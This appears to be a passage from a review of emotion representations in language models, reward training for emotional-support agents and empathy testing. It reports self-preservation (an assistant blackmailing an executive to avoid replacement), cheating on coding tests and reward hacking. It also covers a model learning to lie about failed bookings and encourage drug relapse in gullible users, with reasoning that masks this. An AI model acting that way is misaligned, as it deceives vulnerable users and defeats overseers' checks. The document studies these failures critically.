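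An agent with too much of the "loving" vector might likewise accept the claim that an earlier flight would have saved the father. With too little, it might point out that there is no evidence for the claim without saying anything kind. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest aiming for a balance like that of a trusted adviser, or trying to separate warmth from agreement in training. Their experiment shows that warmth and agreement are connected in this model when researchers steer it with the vectors, but it doesn't show that the two can't be separated. Claude's unsteered reply about the paintings was both kind and honest. Separately, training a model to be warm can also make its answers less accurate.

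Ordinary training also changes which emotions are active. Compared with the version that had only learned to predict text, the finished Claude had more activity for "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and less for "playful" and "enthusiastic". In one test, a user said they had stopped talking to most people because Claude was the first to really listen. The earlier version said it was honoured by the user's trust before raising a concern, and hoped to maintain their "special connection". The finished, gloomier version gave this user a better answer by saying directly that the isolation was a warning sign.

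The tone of a reply doesn't always reveal which emotion vectors are influencing it. In tests where Claude had to write code that met impossible requirements, it cheated about 5 percent of the time when steered strongly against "desperate" and about 70 percent when steered strongly towards it. In one of these runs, the model cheated while its written reasoning remained composed. In another experiment, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned of an executive's affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of runs without steering, in 72 percent when steered towards "desperate", and in none when steered towards "calm".

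These results also suggest that vulnerability would be easier to give a machine than empathy. Claude has no body, but a stronger representation of desperation made it more willing to harm someone to save itself. This doesn't refute the proposal from Damasio's group, which calls for vulnerability and empathy together.

Anthropic warns against training a model to hide negative emotions, because the underlying representations might remain and the model might learn to conceal things more generally. Anthropic recommends monitoring the emotion vectors instead, so that a surge in the "desperate" vector could trigger extra checks.

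### Replications on open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's internal activity, so they have repeated parts of the study on models that anyone can download. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) followed the published method most closely and generated a new set of 205,200 stories. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) tested two smaller models with far fewer stories. Both studies checked whether the main ways in which the vectors differ correlate with human ratings of valence and arousal, where a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

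| Model | Study | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sofroniew and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Hollowell | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | van der Ben and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Apertus-8B | van der Ben and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.45 |

The figures for the last two models are the best that van der Ben and colleagues found at any depth in the network. Valence replicates well, but arousal replicates less reliably. Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated because the match appeared only with all 171 emotions and in the later part of the network. In van der Ben and colleagues' study, the arousal correlation was at most 0.21 when Apertus had written the stories.

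However, a match with human ratings is weak evidence for functional emotions. Hollowell found a valence correlation of 0.48 in the model's stored representations of single tokens, before it had processed any context, so some of the pattern comes from vocabulary alone. Sofroniew and colleagues had said they weren't surprised by the pattern. Steering is the more important test, and neither replication tried it.

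Other studies have also steered models using emotion representations. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed behaviour at every model size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). But Anthropic's method for extracting the vectors, applied directly, did not produce vectors organised by valence in any of the small models. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three raters, who didn't know which outputs were which, agreed that steering between joy and anger had shifted the tone as intended. But steering towards anger mostly produced garbled profanity, an example of how steering too strongly can break a model.

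Evidence that steering changes decisions is weaker. *Gemotions*, an informal replication on the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, repeated the blackmail experiment with 100 runs per condition. The model blackmailed in 86 percent of runs without steering, 82 percent with "calm" added, 89 percent with "desperate" added and 91 percent with "calm" subtracted. The order fits Anthropic's result, but differences this small could be due to chance.

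In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) used a stricter control. They removed emotion-related activity from two small Qwen models that were judging whether tweets were positive or negative, then compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random activity of about the same size. Removing emotion-related activity lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points more than removing random activity in one model, and by 1.1 points more in the other. On sentences from film reviews, the extra drop was smaller and could have been due to chance. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results don't establish a specifically emotional mechanism.

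Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, steered three open models along valence and arousal instead of towards particular emotions. Sycophancy rose when they raised arousal and fell when they lowered it. In Claude, by contrast, steering towards "calm", a low-arousal emotion, increased sycophancy. The studies used different models, vectors and tests, so both results could be correct for the models tested. Designers therefore can't assume that calming models will have the same effect on all of them.

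Sun and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation of why steering works. Words typical of refusing, such as "sorry" and "can't", differ in valence and arousal from words typical of complying, such as "sure". Steering makes one group more likely, and the rest of the reply follows from how it began. Steering toward lower arousal raised refusals on one set of harmless requests from 20 to 86 percent.

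Some of Claude's behaviour may have the same explanation, since the "loving" vector directly makes words such as "treasure" more likely. That explanation fits less well with the run in which the "desperate" vector led to cheating but left no emotional words in the text. It is well established that language models represent emotion concepts and that steering can change their tone. The claim that these representations drive complex decisions still rests mainly on one company's study of one model.

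### Whether a machine could share a feeling

The philosophers Carlos Montemayor and Abrol Fairweather and the bioethicist Jodi Halpern argue that machines can't have emotional empathy. The Daily Californian's *In New Paper, Faculty Members Argue AI Is No Substitute for Empathy* (2021) summarises their case that simulating empathy with AI is impossible because AI cannot experience emotion, and immoral because patients in distress deserve human empathy.

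The argument that AI can't have emotional empathy has two premises. The first is that emotional empathy requires experiencing an emotion, and the second is that AI can't experience any. The first follows from the usual definition of emotional empathy, which functional emotions don't meet unless the model also feels something, so critics have to dispute the second.

Anthropic's study doesn't settle that premise, because it measured only representations and behaviour. The locality of the vectors doesn't support Montemayor and colleagues, since a brief feeling would still be a feeling. If feelings depend on a heartbeat, hormones or bodily needs, the fact that current systems lack these is a better reason to accept the premise for them. But it doesn't support the stronger claim that no machine could ever feel. If feelings come from regulating a vulnerable body, as Damasio thinks, someone might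 one day build a machine with a suitable body. To rule out such a machine having feelings, Montemayor and colleagues would need to show that only a living organism can feel, which nobody has done.

A separate moral claim is that a patient might deserve a human listener even if machines could feel, perhaps because leaving someone to a machine is itself a kind of neglect. By contrast, *In praise of empathic AI* asks when AI expressions of empathy help people and when they harm them, without assuming that the AI has to feel anything. A considerate reply from a machine may be better than no reply for someone who has nobody to call at four in the morning.

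Shared feeling helps a human listener in several ways. It draws attention to what matters, so a listener who feels a pang at "If I had flown home sooner" is unlikely to answer with advice about the brother. It lasts, so the listener remembers to ask again in a week. It also moves people to help without being asked. An agent could direct its attention using a good representation of the user's guilt, and follow up using a stored note. Reproducing the motivation to help is harder, since a reminder to check on someone isn't the same as wanting them to be all right, though a designer could still make the agent act as if it wanted that.

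Shared feeling also has drawbacks. A friend who is overwhelmed by the story may change the subject or need comforting themselves. The agent in the reward example showed the same fault, without feeling anything, when it announced its own helplessness.

Suppose two agents send the same words at the same moments for a year, but only one of them feels anything. Nobody could tell them apart from their transcripts. The difference would be whether "I'm so sad for you" was true, and whether anyone had been sad with the person.

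That may matter a great deal to some people. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) argues that the answer depends on the use. An assistant that helps with care tasks may not need to make a patient feel truly cared for. In therapy or the long-term treatment of chronic illness, feeling cared for goes with better health, and some researchers argue that the patient must sense that the carer has real feelings and is genuinely motivated to help. What these researchers describe, though, is something the patient perceives, and a patient can perceive care that isn't there. (Whether that deceives users is a question of its own.)

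An agent doesn't have to feel anything to meet most of the needs of the person in the running example. It needs accurate representations of emotion, the memory to use them later, and training that keeps it from agreeing with the person just to be kind. If the person needs someone else to grieve with them, there is no good reason to think that present systems can.

### If the agent could suffer

Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have *moral status*, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake. In October 2026, it announced a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards them that applies only in extreme cases. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer, according to Business Standard's report on the ban. TechSpot reported in December that he had also called protecting models' welfare "very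 dangerous", arguing that telling models in training that their welfare matters would make them very hard to control.

Finding functional emotions in a model doesn't show which of these positions is right. Anthropic says its findings do not show whether models feel anything, and the claim that they feel nothing also needs evidence. A model's own statements are weak evidence, since a system trained on human writing can describe suffering fluently whether or not it suffers.

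The disagreement affects the designs in this section. If an agent might be able to suffer, giving it a sadness it must relieve or a body it fears losing could create suffering for the sake of better conversations. If Suleyman is right, the same agent wouldn't suffer, but its concern for itself could still make it harder to control. On either view, a designer would need a strong reason to give a support agent needs or fears of its own, and better replies to a grieving user don't seem to require them.

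## Training with emotional rewards

An agent with no feelings of its own can still learn from other people's. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so the designer of a support agent has to find a number that goes up when the support is good. It can come from a rater's judgement of the reply, from the mood of a simulated user, or from the reaction of a real one. (A drive inside the agent can also supply it, with the risk that the agent learns to relieve itself.)

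The choice matters because these people can disagree. A rater might give the highest score to a reply that recognizes the guilt about the flight, while the person who wrote the message might prefer to hear that there is nothing to feel guilty about, whether or not that's true.

### Rewarding a rater's judgement

In *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) based the reward for their method, EmpRL, on human ratings of the three mechanisms of expressed empathy: emotional reaction, interpretation and exploration. Crowd workers had already labelled about 3,000 replies from mental health forums as having none, a little or a lot of each, and the team trained three classifiers to predict these labels.

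A small model called T5 then wrote replies to messages from EmpatheticDialogues. The classifiers compared each reply with the one a person had written to the same message. The reward is the product of the probabilities that T5's reply has the same level of each mechanism as the person's:

reward = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

If the probabilities are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the reward is 0.36. Another term penalises T5 for drifting too far from how it wrote before, which keeps the replies fluent.

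EmpRL rewards T5 for matching the level of empathy in a human reply, rather than for showing as much empathy as possible. If the human reply contained no questions, T5 would lose some reward for asking a searching one. This discourages gushing, but it also ties the model to what a crowd worker happened to write.

The training raised the match with human replies from 65.7 to 69.4 percent, but the same classifiers produced both the reward and this score, so the improvement may partly reflect the classifiers' quirks. Three graduate students from the research team also rated replies for empathy without knowing which system had written them. EmpRL averaged 3.73 out of 5, while ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5, a far larger model, averaged 4.19 without this training.

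### How RLVER works

A rater judges one reply at a time, but comforting someone usually takes several. In *RLVER* (2025), Wang, Ma and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent rewarded a model for how a simulated user felt at the end of a whole conversation. They presented the method at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2026.

The simulated user comes from an earlier Tencent project, which Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, built to test models. A language model, by default DeepSeek-V3, plays the person. With invented details from the running example, training goes like this:

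1. The simulator receives a persona, such as a reserved accountant of 34, and a background, such as the father's death, the missed flight and the brother's silence. It also receives a goal for the conversation and a *hidden intention*, which it may hint at but not reveal. Here the person wants someone to agree that they are not at fault.
2. The agent reads the person's message, writes its reasoning between two markers, and then writes a reply. A reply without the markers earns nothing. (Wang and colleagues also trained versions that answered directly.)
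3. The simulator works out what the reply was trying to convey, whether it suited the hidden intention, and what the person would think and feel. It then changes the person's mood, a score from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points in either direction. If the mood was 50 and the agent wrote "You must be worn out," it might rise to 54.
4. The simulator writes the person's next message to fit the new mood. At 80 the person is fairly positive, and at 20 they are curt or despairing.
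5. The conversation ends when the mood reaches 100, when it falls below 10, or when the turns run out. The final mood divided by 100 is the reward, so a conversation that ends at 85 earns 0.85.

The background also specifies which kinds of reply will raise or lower the person's mood. This makes the simulated user's reactions more consistent than if a model generated them afresh each time. It also means that, before the conversation starts, another language model has defined what good support is for that person.

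Wang and colleagues compared two methods of training the agent on the reward. *Proximal Policy Optimization*, or PPO, trains an additional network to predict the reward. It makes replies more likely when they lead to more reward than predicted, and it limits the size of each update to keep training stable. *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, works without this network. It has the agent attempt the same scenario several times, four in this case, and compares the attempts.

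### What the training changed

Wang and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, trained the agent on 500 scenarios, and tested it on 100 others. They call this test the Sentient Benchmark, and its score is the average final mood. The table also gives scores for casual chat with simulated users and for MATH500, a set of math problems.

| Version | Sentient Benchmark | Reached 100 | Fell below 10 | Casual chat | MATH500 |
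|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 | 77.8 |
| PPO | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 | 76.2 |
| PPO with reasoning | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 | 76.6 |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 | 77.4 |
| GRPO with reasoning | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 | 75.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, for comparison | 82.4 | 55% | 4% | 83.3 | not given |

The best version of the small model came close in emotional support to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest models. It also improved a lot in casual chat but stayed about 21 points behind, so it had caught up mainly in the kind of conversation it was trained on.

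The training had little effect on other abilities. For the best version, the MATH500 score fell from 77.8 to 76.6, a score for following instructions fell from 70.4 to 68.6, and a coding score rose slightly. These tests don't measure whether the agent tells a distressed user the truth.

Reasoning before replying helped with both training methods. Under PPO, as judged by a language model, the version with reasoning improved most at understanding the person's feelings and underlying needs, while the version without it improved most at practical suggestions. Understanding would be more useful for the message about the father, since the sender hasn't asked for suggestions yet.

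Training with a harsher simulated user produced worse models. Wang and colleagues built a simulated user that revealed less about itself and responded well to only 33 percent of supportive moves, compared with 52 percent for the ordinary one. With reasoning, the model trained with the harsher user scored 66.4 on the Sentient Benchmark, compared with 79.2 for the model trained with the ordinary one. Without reasoning, the scores were 19.8 and 61.7. More surprisingly, the models trained with the harsher user also did worse when tested with that user. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak model rarely pleased the harsher user, so it got too little feedback to learn what worked.

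The agents also began to praise users more and to show more of what Wang and colleagues call "deep empathy". They describe these changes as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. In the best version, deep empathy became about eight times as frequent, while advice remained rare.

Some of the increase may come from praise and invented stories rather than a better understanding of what the person wants, and the figures don't separate these. In 57 of the 500 training scenarios, the person's hidden intention is to receive sincere praise for something they did, so the reward favours praise by design. The deep empathy category also includes claiming a similar experience in order to agree with the user, and telling personal stories, which an agent has to invent.

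### Whether the reward is verifiable

The V in RLVER stands for "verifiable", a term from training on mathematics and code. A program can check a mathematical answer against the known solution, and anyone who repeats the check gets the same result. In RLVER, DeepSeek-V3 estimates how much better a reply such as "You must be worn out" makes a simulated user feel, and there is no known answer to check that estimate against.

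The simulator writes down its reasons for each change in mood, and a reader can check whether those reasons fit the persona and the hidden intention. This is an advantage over a classifier that gives only a number, but it doesn't guarantee that the score is correct. Two careful readers could still disagree about whether the accountant's mood should rise by four points or fall by two.

Wang and colleagues also call the scores deterministic, which would mean that the same conversation always gets the same score, but this is doubtful for a language model. In *EMPATH*, Chacón Sartori (2026) ran emotional-support chatbots through identical tests five times. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a later model from the same company, produced a different conversation every time, even at the setting that should remove random variation. The test covered chatbots rather than simulators, but a simulator is also a language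 model and writes its reasoning before it gives a score.

The evidence that the mood score reflects real feelings is also weak. Zhang and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.82 between the final mood and the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire on how clients see a counsellor. No client filled in the questionnaire; instead, DeepSeek-V3 read the simulated person's private thoughts and rated how well they matched 12 of its statements. DeepSeek-V3 was also the default simulator, so the correlation mostly shows that the model's scores agree with the reasons it generated for them.

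The larger problem is that DeepSeek-V3 simulates the user in both training and testing. The test scenarios are new, but the simulator's preferences are the same, so an agent that had only learned to match those preferences would still score highly.

A test by a different team suggests that much of RLVER's gain is specific to the training partner whose simulated emotions supplied the rewards. *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the released RLVER model on EQ-Bench3, which measures emotional intelligence using another language model as the judge. The model scored 61.8 out of 100, compared with 60.1 for the original Qwen model. EQ-Bench3 covers a wider range of social skills, so nobody should expect a sixfold improvement there too. Still, a gain of less than two points means that the rise from 13.3 to 79.2 with the training partner is a poor guide to how much better the agent would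 be with anyone else.

### When false comfort earns the most

GRPO's arithmetic shows how a reward based on mood can teach an agent to say false things. Suppose the agent answers the message about the father in four ways, and each reply leads to a different conversation. GRPO calculates an *advantage* for each conversation:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

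Training makes behaviour more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. The rewards in the table are invented, and the last two columns show what happens when the designer subtracts a penalty for falsehood from the first reward.

| Reply | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with a penalty of 0.30 | Advantage with a penalty of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I've looked into it, and an earlier flight wouldn't have saved him." | 0.85 | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
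| "You keep going back to that flight. What happened in those last few days?" | 0.60 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| "I'm so sorry about your dad." | 0.40 | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| "Try writing your brother a letter." | 0.35 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.7 |

The first reply is false because the agent hasn't looked into anything and doesn't know what the father died of. But the person believes it and feels better. Its reward is 0.30 above the average of 0.55, and the standard deviation is about 0.197, so its advantage is 0.30 / 0.197, or about 1.5. The honest question's reward is only 0.05 above the average, so GRPO reinforces the false comfort six times as strongly.

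The honest question ranks first once the penalty exceeds 0.25, but training discourages the false reply only once the penalty exceeds 0.40 and the reply's advantage turns negative. With a penalty of 0.30, for example, the false reply's reward of 0.55 is still above the new average of 0.475, so training continues to make it more likely.

Something also has to detect the falsehood, and the simulated user can't, because it is playing someone who has no way to check. A separate judge could notice that the agent had no way to look into the death, but whenever the judge missed this, the false reply would keep its advantage of 1.5.

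RLVER has no such penalty. The agent is instructed to improve a friend's mood or bring the friendship closer, and the reward has no term for truth. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the person wants the agent to agree that they aren't at fault. In another 132, the person wants critical analysis or help reflecting on themselves, so agreeing doesn't always raise the reward. But the agent can learn to distinguish these people and tell each of them what they want to hear.

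### Scoring both sides of the exchange

PERM, the method that EmoLLM competed with, adds a judge that isn't on either side. Wang and colleagues based it on the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard's idea that empathy is a cycle, in which one person understands another and expresses it, and the other takes it in. The agent writes an analysis of the person's situation and then a reply, and GPT-4o-mini gives three scores:

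- *resonation*, for whether the analysis identifies the person's feelings, their causes and what the person needs
- *expression*, for whether the reply conveys this warmly and naturally
- *reception*, for whether the person would feel understood and supported

PERM combines the scores with a harmonic mean, which falls sharply if any one of them is low:

empathy reward = 3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception)

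Suppose a reply to the message about the father sounds lovely but is based on an analysis that misses the guilt. It might score 0.3 for resonation and 0.9 for the other two. The ordinary average of these scores is 0.70, but the harmonic mean is 0.54. EmpRL's classifiers score only the reply, so they couldn't penalise a poor analysis behind it.

A fourth score, B, comes from the position of a bystander. It is high for replies that are clear, concise and accurate, and low for repetition and flattery. PERM uses it only as a penalty:

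total reward = empathy reward + 0.5 × (B − 1)

Training without the bystander raised the model's warmth score from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20, but lowered its score for handling social situations in practice from 13.4 to 12.5 and its overall EQ-Bench3 score from 66.6 to 64.9. Removing resonation, the part of the reward for accurate understanding, lowered the overall score the most, to 62.3. Removing expression had little effect.

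It is less clear whether the bystander score would prevent the false comfort about the flight. The largest possible penalty is 0.5, so if the four rewards in the GRPO example were PERM's empathy rewards, the false reply would need a bystander score below 0.2 to lose the required 0.40. But that score also covers clarity, length and repetition, and the false reply is short, clear and not repetitive. A designer who cares about truth would do better to score truth separately and give it more weight.

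People liked PERM's replies, but in some comparisons they preferred them less often than the summary figure of 70 percent. In a blind study, 68 participants compared replies for empathy. On messages from EmpatheticDialogues, they preferred PERM to the original model in 62.5 percent of cases. Against a model trained with a general-purpose reward, PERM won 66.7 percent of the empathy comparisons on EQ-Bench3 but only half on EmpatheticDialogues. The study compared single replies. PERM also trains on single replies, so it can't reward an agent for asking a question that becomes useful only a few turns later.

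### Anger, trust and credit for single turns

GRPO, as RLVER uses it, has the opposite weakness. It assigns one advantage to a whole conversation, so a clumsy remark in a conversation that ends well is reinforced as much as the replies that repaired the damage. In *EIBench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by replacing the single mood score with two. One measures negative emotion, such as anger or despair, and the other measures how far the user trusts the agent and is willing to talk to it.

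EIBench has 2,009 scenarios for training and 213 for testing, of four kinds:

- *Support*, where something has upset the user, as in the message about the father.
- *Repair*, where the agent has made a mistake, such as asking how the father is doing months after hearing that he died.
- *Defense*, where the user puts pressure on the agent, for instance by demanding that it call the brother heartless.
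- *Charm*, where the agent starts a conversation with someone new and tries to build rapport.

Each scenario has a starting point and a realistic target for both measures. Suppose that in the repair scene the user's anger starts at 80, has a target of 30, and ends at 55. The agent scores 0.5 for anger because it has covered half the distance to the target. If trust starts at 10, has a target of 50, and ends at 20, the agent scores 0.25 for trust. The final score is the average, 0.375. The score is negative if the user ends up worse off than at the start. The target for anger is above zero because few people would be perfectly calm a few minutes after such a mistake.

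Zhu and colleagues also use the changes after each turn for training. A turn's credit is the average of the fall in anger and the rise in trust, divided by 100. They subtract the conversation's average credit from each turn's credit, multiply the difference by 15 and add the result to the GRPO advantage for the whole conversation. In this invented case, the advantage for the whole conversation is 0.5.

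| The agent's turn | Change in anger | Change in trust | Credit | Final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits that it forgot and apologises | −20 | +5 | 0.125 | 1.5 |
| Explains at length how its memory works | +10 | −5 | −0.075 | −1.5 |
| Asks whether the user wants to talk about him | −15 | +10 | 0.125 | 1.5 |

The average credit is about 0.058. The explanation's credit is 0.133 below this, which lowers its advantage by 2 points, so training discourages it even though the conversation went fairly well. (Real differences between turns are usually smaller.) Subtracting the average makes the adjustments add up to zero, so they move credit between turns without changing the credit for the conversation as a whole.

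This raised Qwen3-8B's score from −22.4 to 22.4 on a scale from −100 to 100. The score reached only −4.9 without credit for single turns, and 10.0 without subtracting the average. Other abilities again declined slightly, with the score on a hard mathematics test falling from 70.0 to 67.9.

Zhu and colleagues also tested their model with a simulator that wasn't used in training, a check the main RLVER results lack. Their trained 32-billion-parameter model scored 28.7 with Qwen3-Max, the training simulator, and beat all 15 existing models they tested. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the simulator, it scored 18.9 and seven of the 15 did better, though most of the improvement from training carried over.

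Each simulator also ranked its own model higher than the other simulator did. Qwen3-Max ranked third among the 15 models when it played the user, but eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked second in its own test and tenth in Qwen3-Max's. Apart from these self-ratings, the two rankings agreed closely (a correlation of 0.93). They also agreed fairly well with a ranking from more than 4,000 human judgements, with correlations of 0.82 for Qwen3-Max and 0.70 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Agreement with human judgements is much stronger evidence than a simulator's agreement with itself. It suggests that simulated users can tell good agents from bad ones, but it doesn't show that people would prefer an agent after weeks of training to score well with a simulator.

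All 15 models scored below zero on defense, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. When users pressured them, the models tended to refuse stiffly or give long, polite, formulaic answers, and the users ended up angrier or less trusting. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on these scenarios from −21.4 to 0.2, so it learned to leave the user no worse off.

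The score measures only how the user feels, so an agent might calm the user and gain their trust by agreeing that the brother was heartless. Unless the simulated user's instructions prevent this, the agent could score higher by giving in than by holding firm.

### Learning to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration of what such gaps can lead to. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

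In one set of conversations, the model acted as a therapist for users who wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and who gave a thumbs up if it supported the idea. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging them to do it. In another set, a booking tool failed with an error the user couldn't see, and the model learned to say that the booking had gone through.

These users all rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues made only 2 percent of the therapy users gullible or overdependent and had the rest give sensible feedback. The model learned to recognise the 2 percent from their descriptions and to encourage harmful behaviour only in them. A group this small is enough because the model can gain their approval without losing any from the other 98 percent.

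Attempts to prevent this worked only in part:

- Adding ordinary safety training, up to three-quarters of the data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but made the model look better on safety tests.
- Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking scenario, though, the model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of their trips, with remarks about the weather, for example.
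- Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language found no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2 percent of users.

When the model wrote out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user. So reading an agent's reasoning, as RLVER and PERM allow, is a weak safeguard if the reward has also shaped that reasoning.

The experiment shows that this can happen, but it doesn't establish that it is common. The users were language models, and the researchers chose situations where they expected manipulation to be rewarded. But the therapy scenario is uncomfortably close to emotional support. An agent trained on thumbs-up ratings could discuss the missed flight honestly with most bereaved users and falsely tell only the most dependent ones that it had looked into the matter.

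### Hearts from real users

Meta has tried a reward of this kind, based on the heart emoji that users can add to its chatbot's replies (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The team trained a classifier on a million examples to predict the chance of a heart, and used its prediction as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

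In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28 percent. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Helpfulness and safety scores fell for both versions, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight.

The classifier reflected two habits of real users. People often give a heart to close a conversation on a happy note, and a model rewarded too strongly for earning hearts learned to end its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!" People also rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the classifier penalised refusals even when they were right. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the classifier's training data, but this hardly helped, so they relied on the safety reward to compensate.

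This gaming is sillier and much less harmful than the behaviour Williams and colleagues produced, and careful weighting limited it. But the live test measured averages over very large numbers of prompts, so a model that treated 2 percent of users badly could easily pass, particularly if those users sent more hearts than others.

A heart also records how someone felt just after reading a reply. The person whose father died might send one for the false comfort in March and learn from a doctor in May, after the model has already been rewarded for the reply, that an earlier flight could have made a difference.

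### What later work has fixed

*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested emotionally trained agents with less cooperative users. In 480 conversations, simulated users manipulated the agent, escalated, or demanded unconditional approval. The scoring penalised formulaic replies. The best RLVER model scored 0.963, compared with 0.761 for the original model of the same size, and none of its conversations collapsed. It also detected the users' hidden intentions 47 percent more often. So the training also helps agents deal with difficult users, at least within this family of simulators.

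The same study found that the trained agent was better than the other model at improving the user's mood, but not significantly better at showing that it had tracked the user's emotional state. This fits the GRPO example, in which the agent is rewarded for the user's final mood and needs to understand the guilt only as far as that helps improve it.

The most useful fix so far is to use different judges to give the reward and evaluate the result. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) train a model with one judge and evaluate it with a panel of three strong models from different families. If the score rises with the training judge but not with the panel, the model has probably learned to exploit its judge. Zhu and colleagues' second simulator works in much the same way.

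A panel of judges can't catch a mistake that all its members share. If every judge sees a grieving person grow calmer and none asks how the agent could know what it told the person, the panel will approve the false comfort. An average score also won't reveal an agent that misleads only its most dependent users. A tester would have to score conversations with those users separately and check what the agent told them.

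## Testing whether an agent is empathetic

Two careful tests of chatbots from the same period gave opposite verdicts. In one, readers rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate than those of crisis-line volunteers. In the other, people who chatted with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 rated it as less empathetic than a human stranger. The two teams had tested different things. Five choices can change the result of a test like this:

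- who judges: an onlooker, the person who receives the reply, or another model
- whether they judge a single reply or a whole conversation
- whether they see a *source label*, which tells them that a person or an AI wrote the message (and may be false)
- which humans the agent competes with
- whether the tester controls for length

### Onlookers and single replies

The crisis-line result comes from *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), which reports four experiments with 556 people in total. Participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. They rated each reply's compassion from 1 to 5 and picked the better reply.

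In the first experiment, the human replies came from the best five of ten online workers, and participants didn't know who had written each reply. GPT-4's replies averaged 4.08 and the workers' averaged 3.50. Cohen's d, which divides the difference by a measure of how much the scores vary, was 0.73. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. In the third experiment, five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line wrote the human replies. Among participants who didn't know the source, GPT-4's replies scored 0.83 points higher and were preferred 74 percent of the time.

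But the volunteers had trained to help people over the telephone. In the experiment they wrote one message to someone they couldn't question or hear, and readers rated their messages no higher than those of the selected online workers. The result shows that GPT-4 wrote better short messages than the volunteers did, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title.

Expert judges have also rated AI answers as more empathetic than human ones. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, 43 licensed mental health clinicians rated answers to readers' questions in a newspaper advice column, without knowing whether an expert or an AI had written them. The AI's answers scored higher for emotional empathy (3.45 versus 3.05 out of 5) and motivational empathy (3.66 versus 3.27). They also scored higher for cognitive empathy, but that difference could have been due to chance.

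In nearly all the comparisons between AI and health staff that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, judges rated replies without knowing who or what wrote them, usually by answering a single question about empathy. Thornton (2026) points out in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* that claims of AI superiority rest on outsiders judging replies to short passages. An outsider, who doesn't have to answer, can admire the question "What do you remember about those last few days?", but the person whose father died might find it unbearable.

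### Length

In the best-known early comparison, which John Ayers and colleagues published in 2023, health professionals rated 45.1 percent of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6 percent of physicians' answers. ChatGPT's median answer was 211 words long, and the physicians' was 52. Quartz attributes ChatGPT's higher ratings to its longer answers. This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it because the answers also differed in many other ways.

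Later evidence suggests that length doesn't fully explain why raters find models more empathic than people. In a study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, raters found GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 more empathic than people with psychology degrees, although none of the models wrote longer replies on average. The people and GPT-4 Turbo both averaged 234 words per reply, Qwen2.5 averaged 166, and Llama 3.1 averaged 147.

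A word limit is fair if the tester wants to know whether a person or a model writes the better 60-word message. But if the tester wants to know what a user would actually get, a limit removes part of the difference, since a model can write 200 words at four in the morning and a tired friend probably won't.

### The same words under another label

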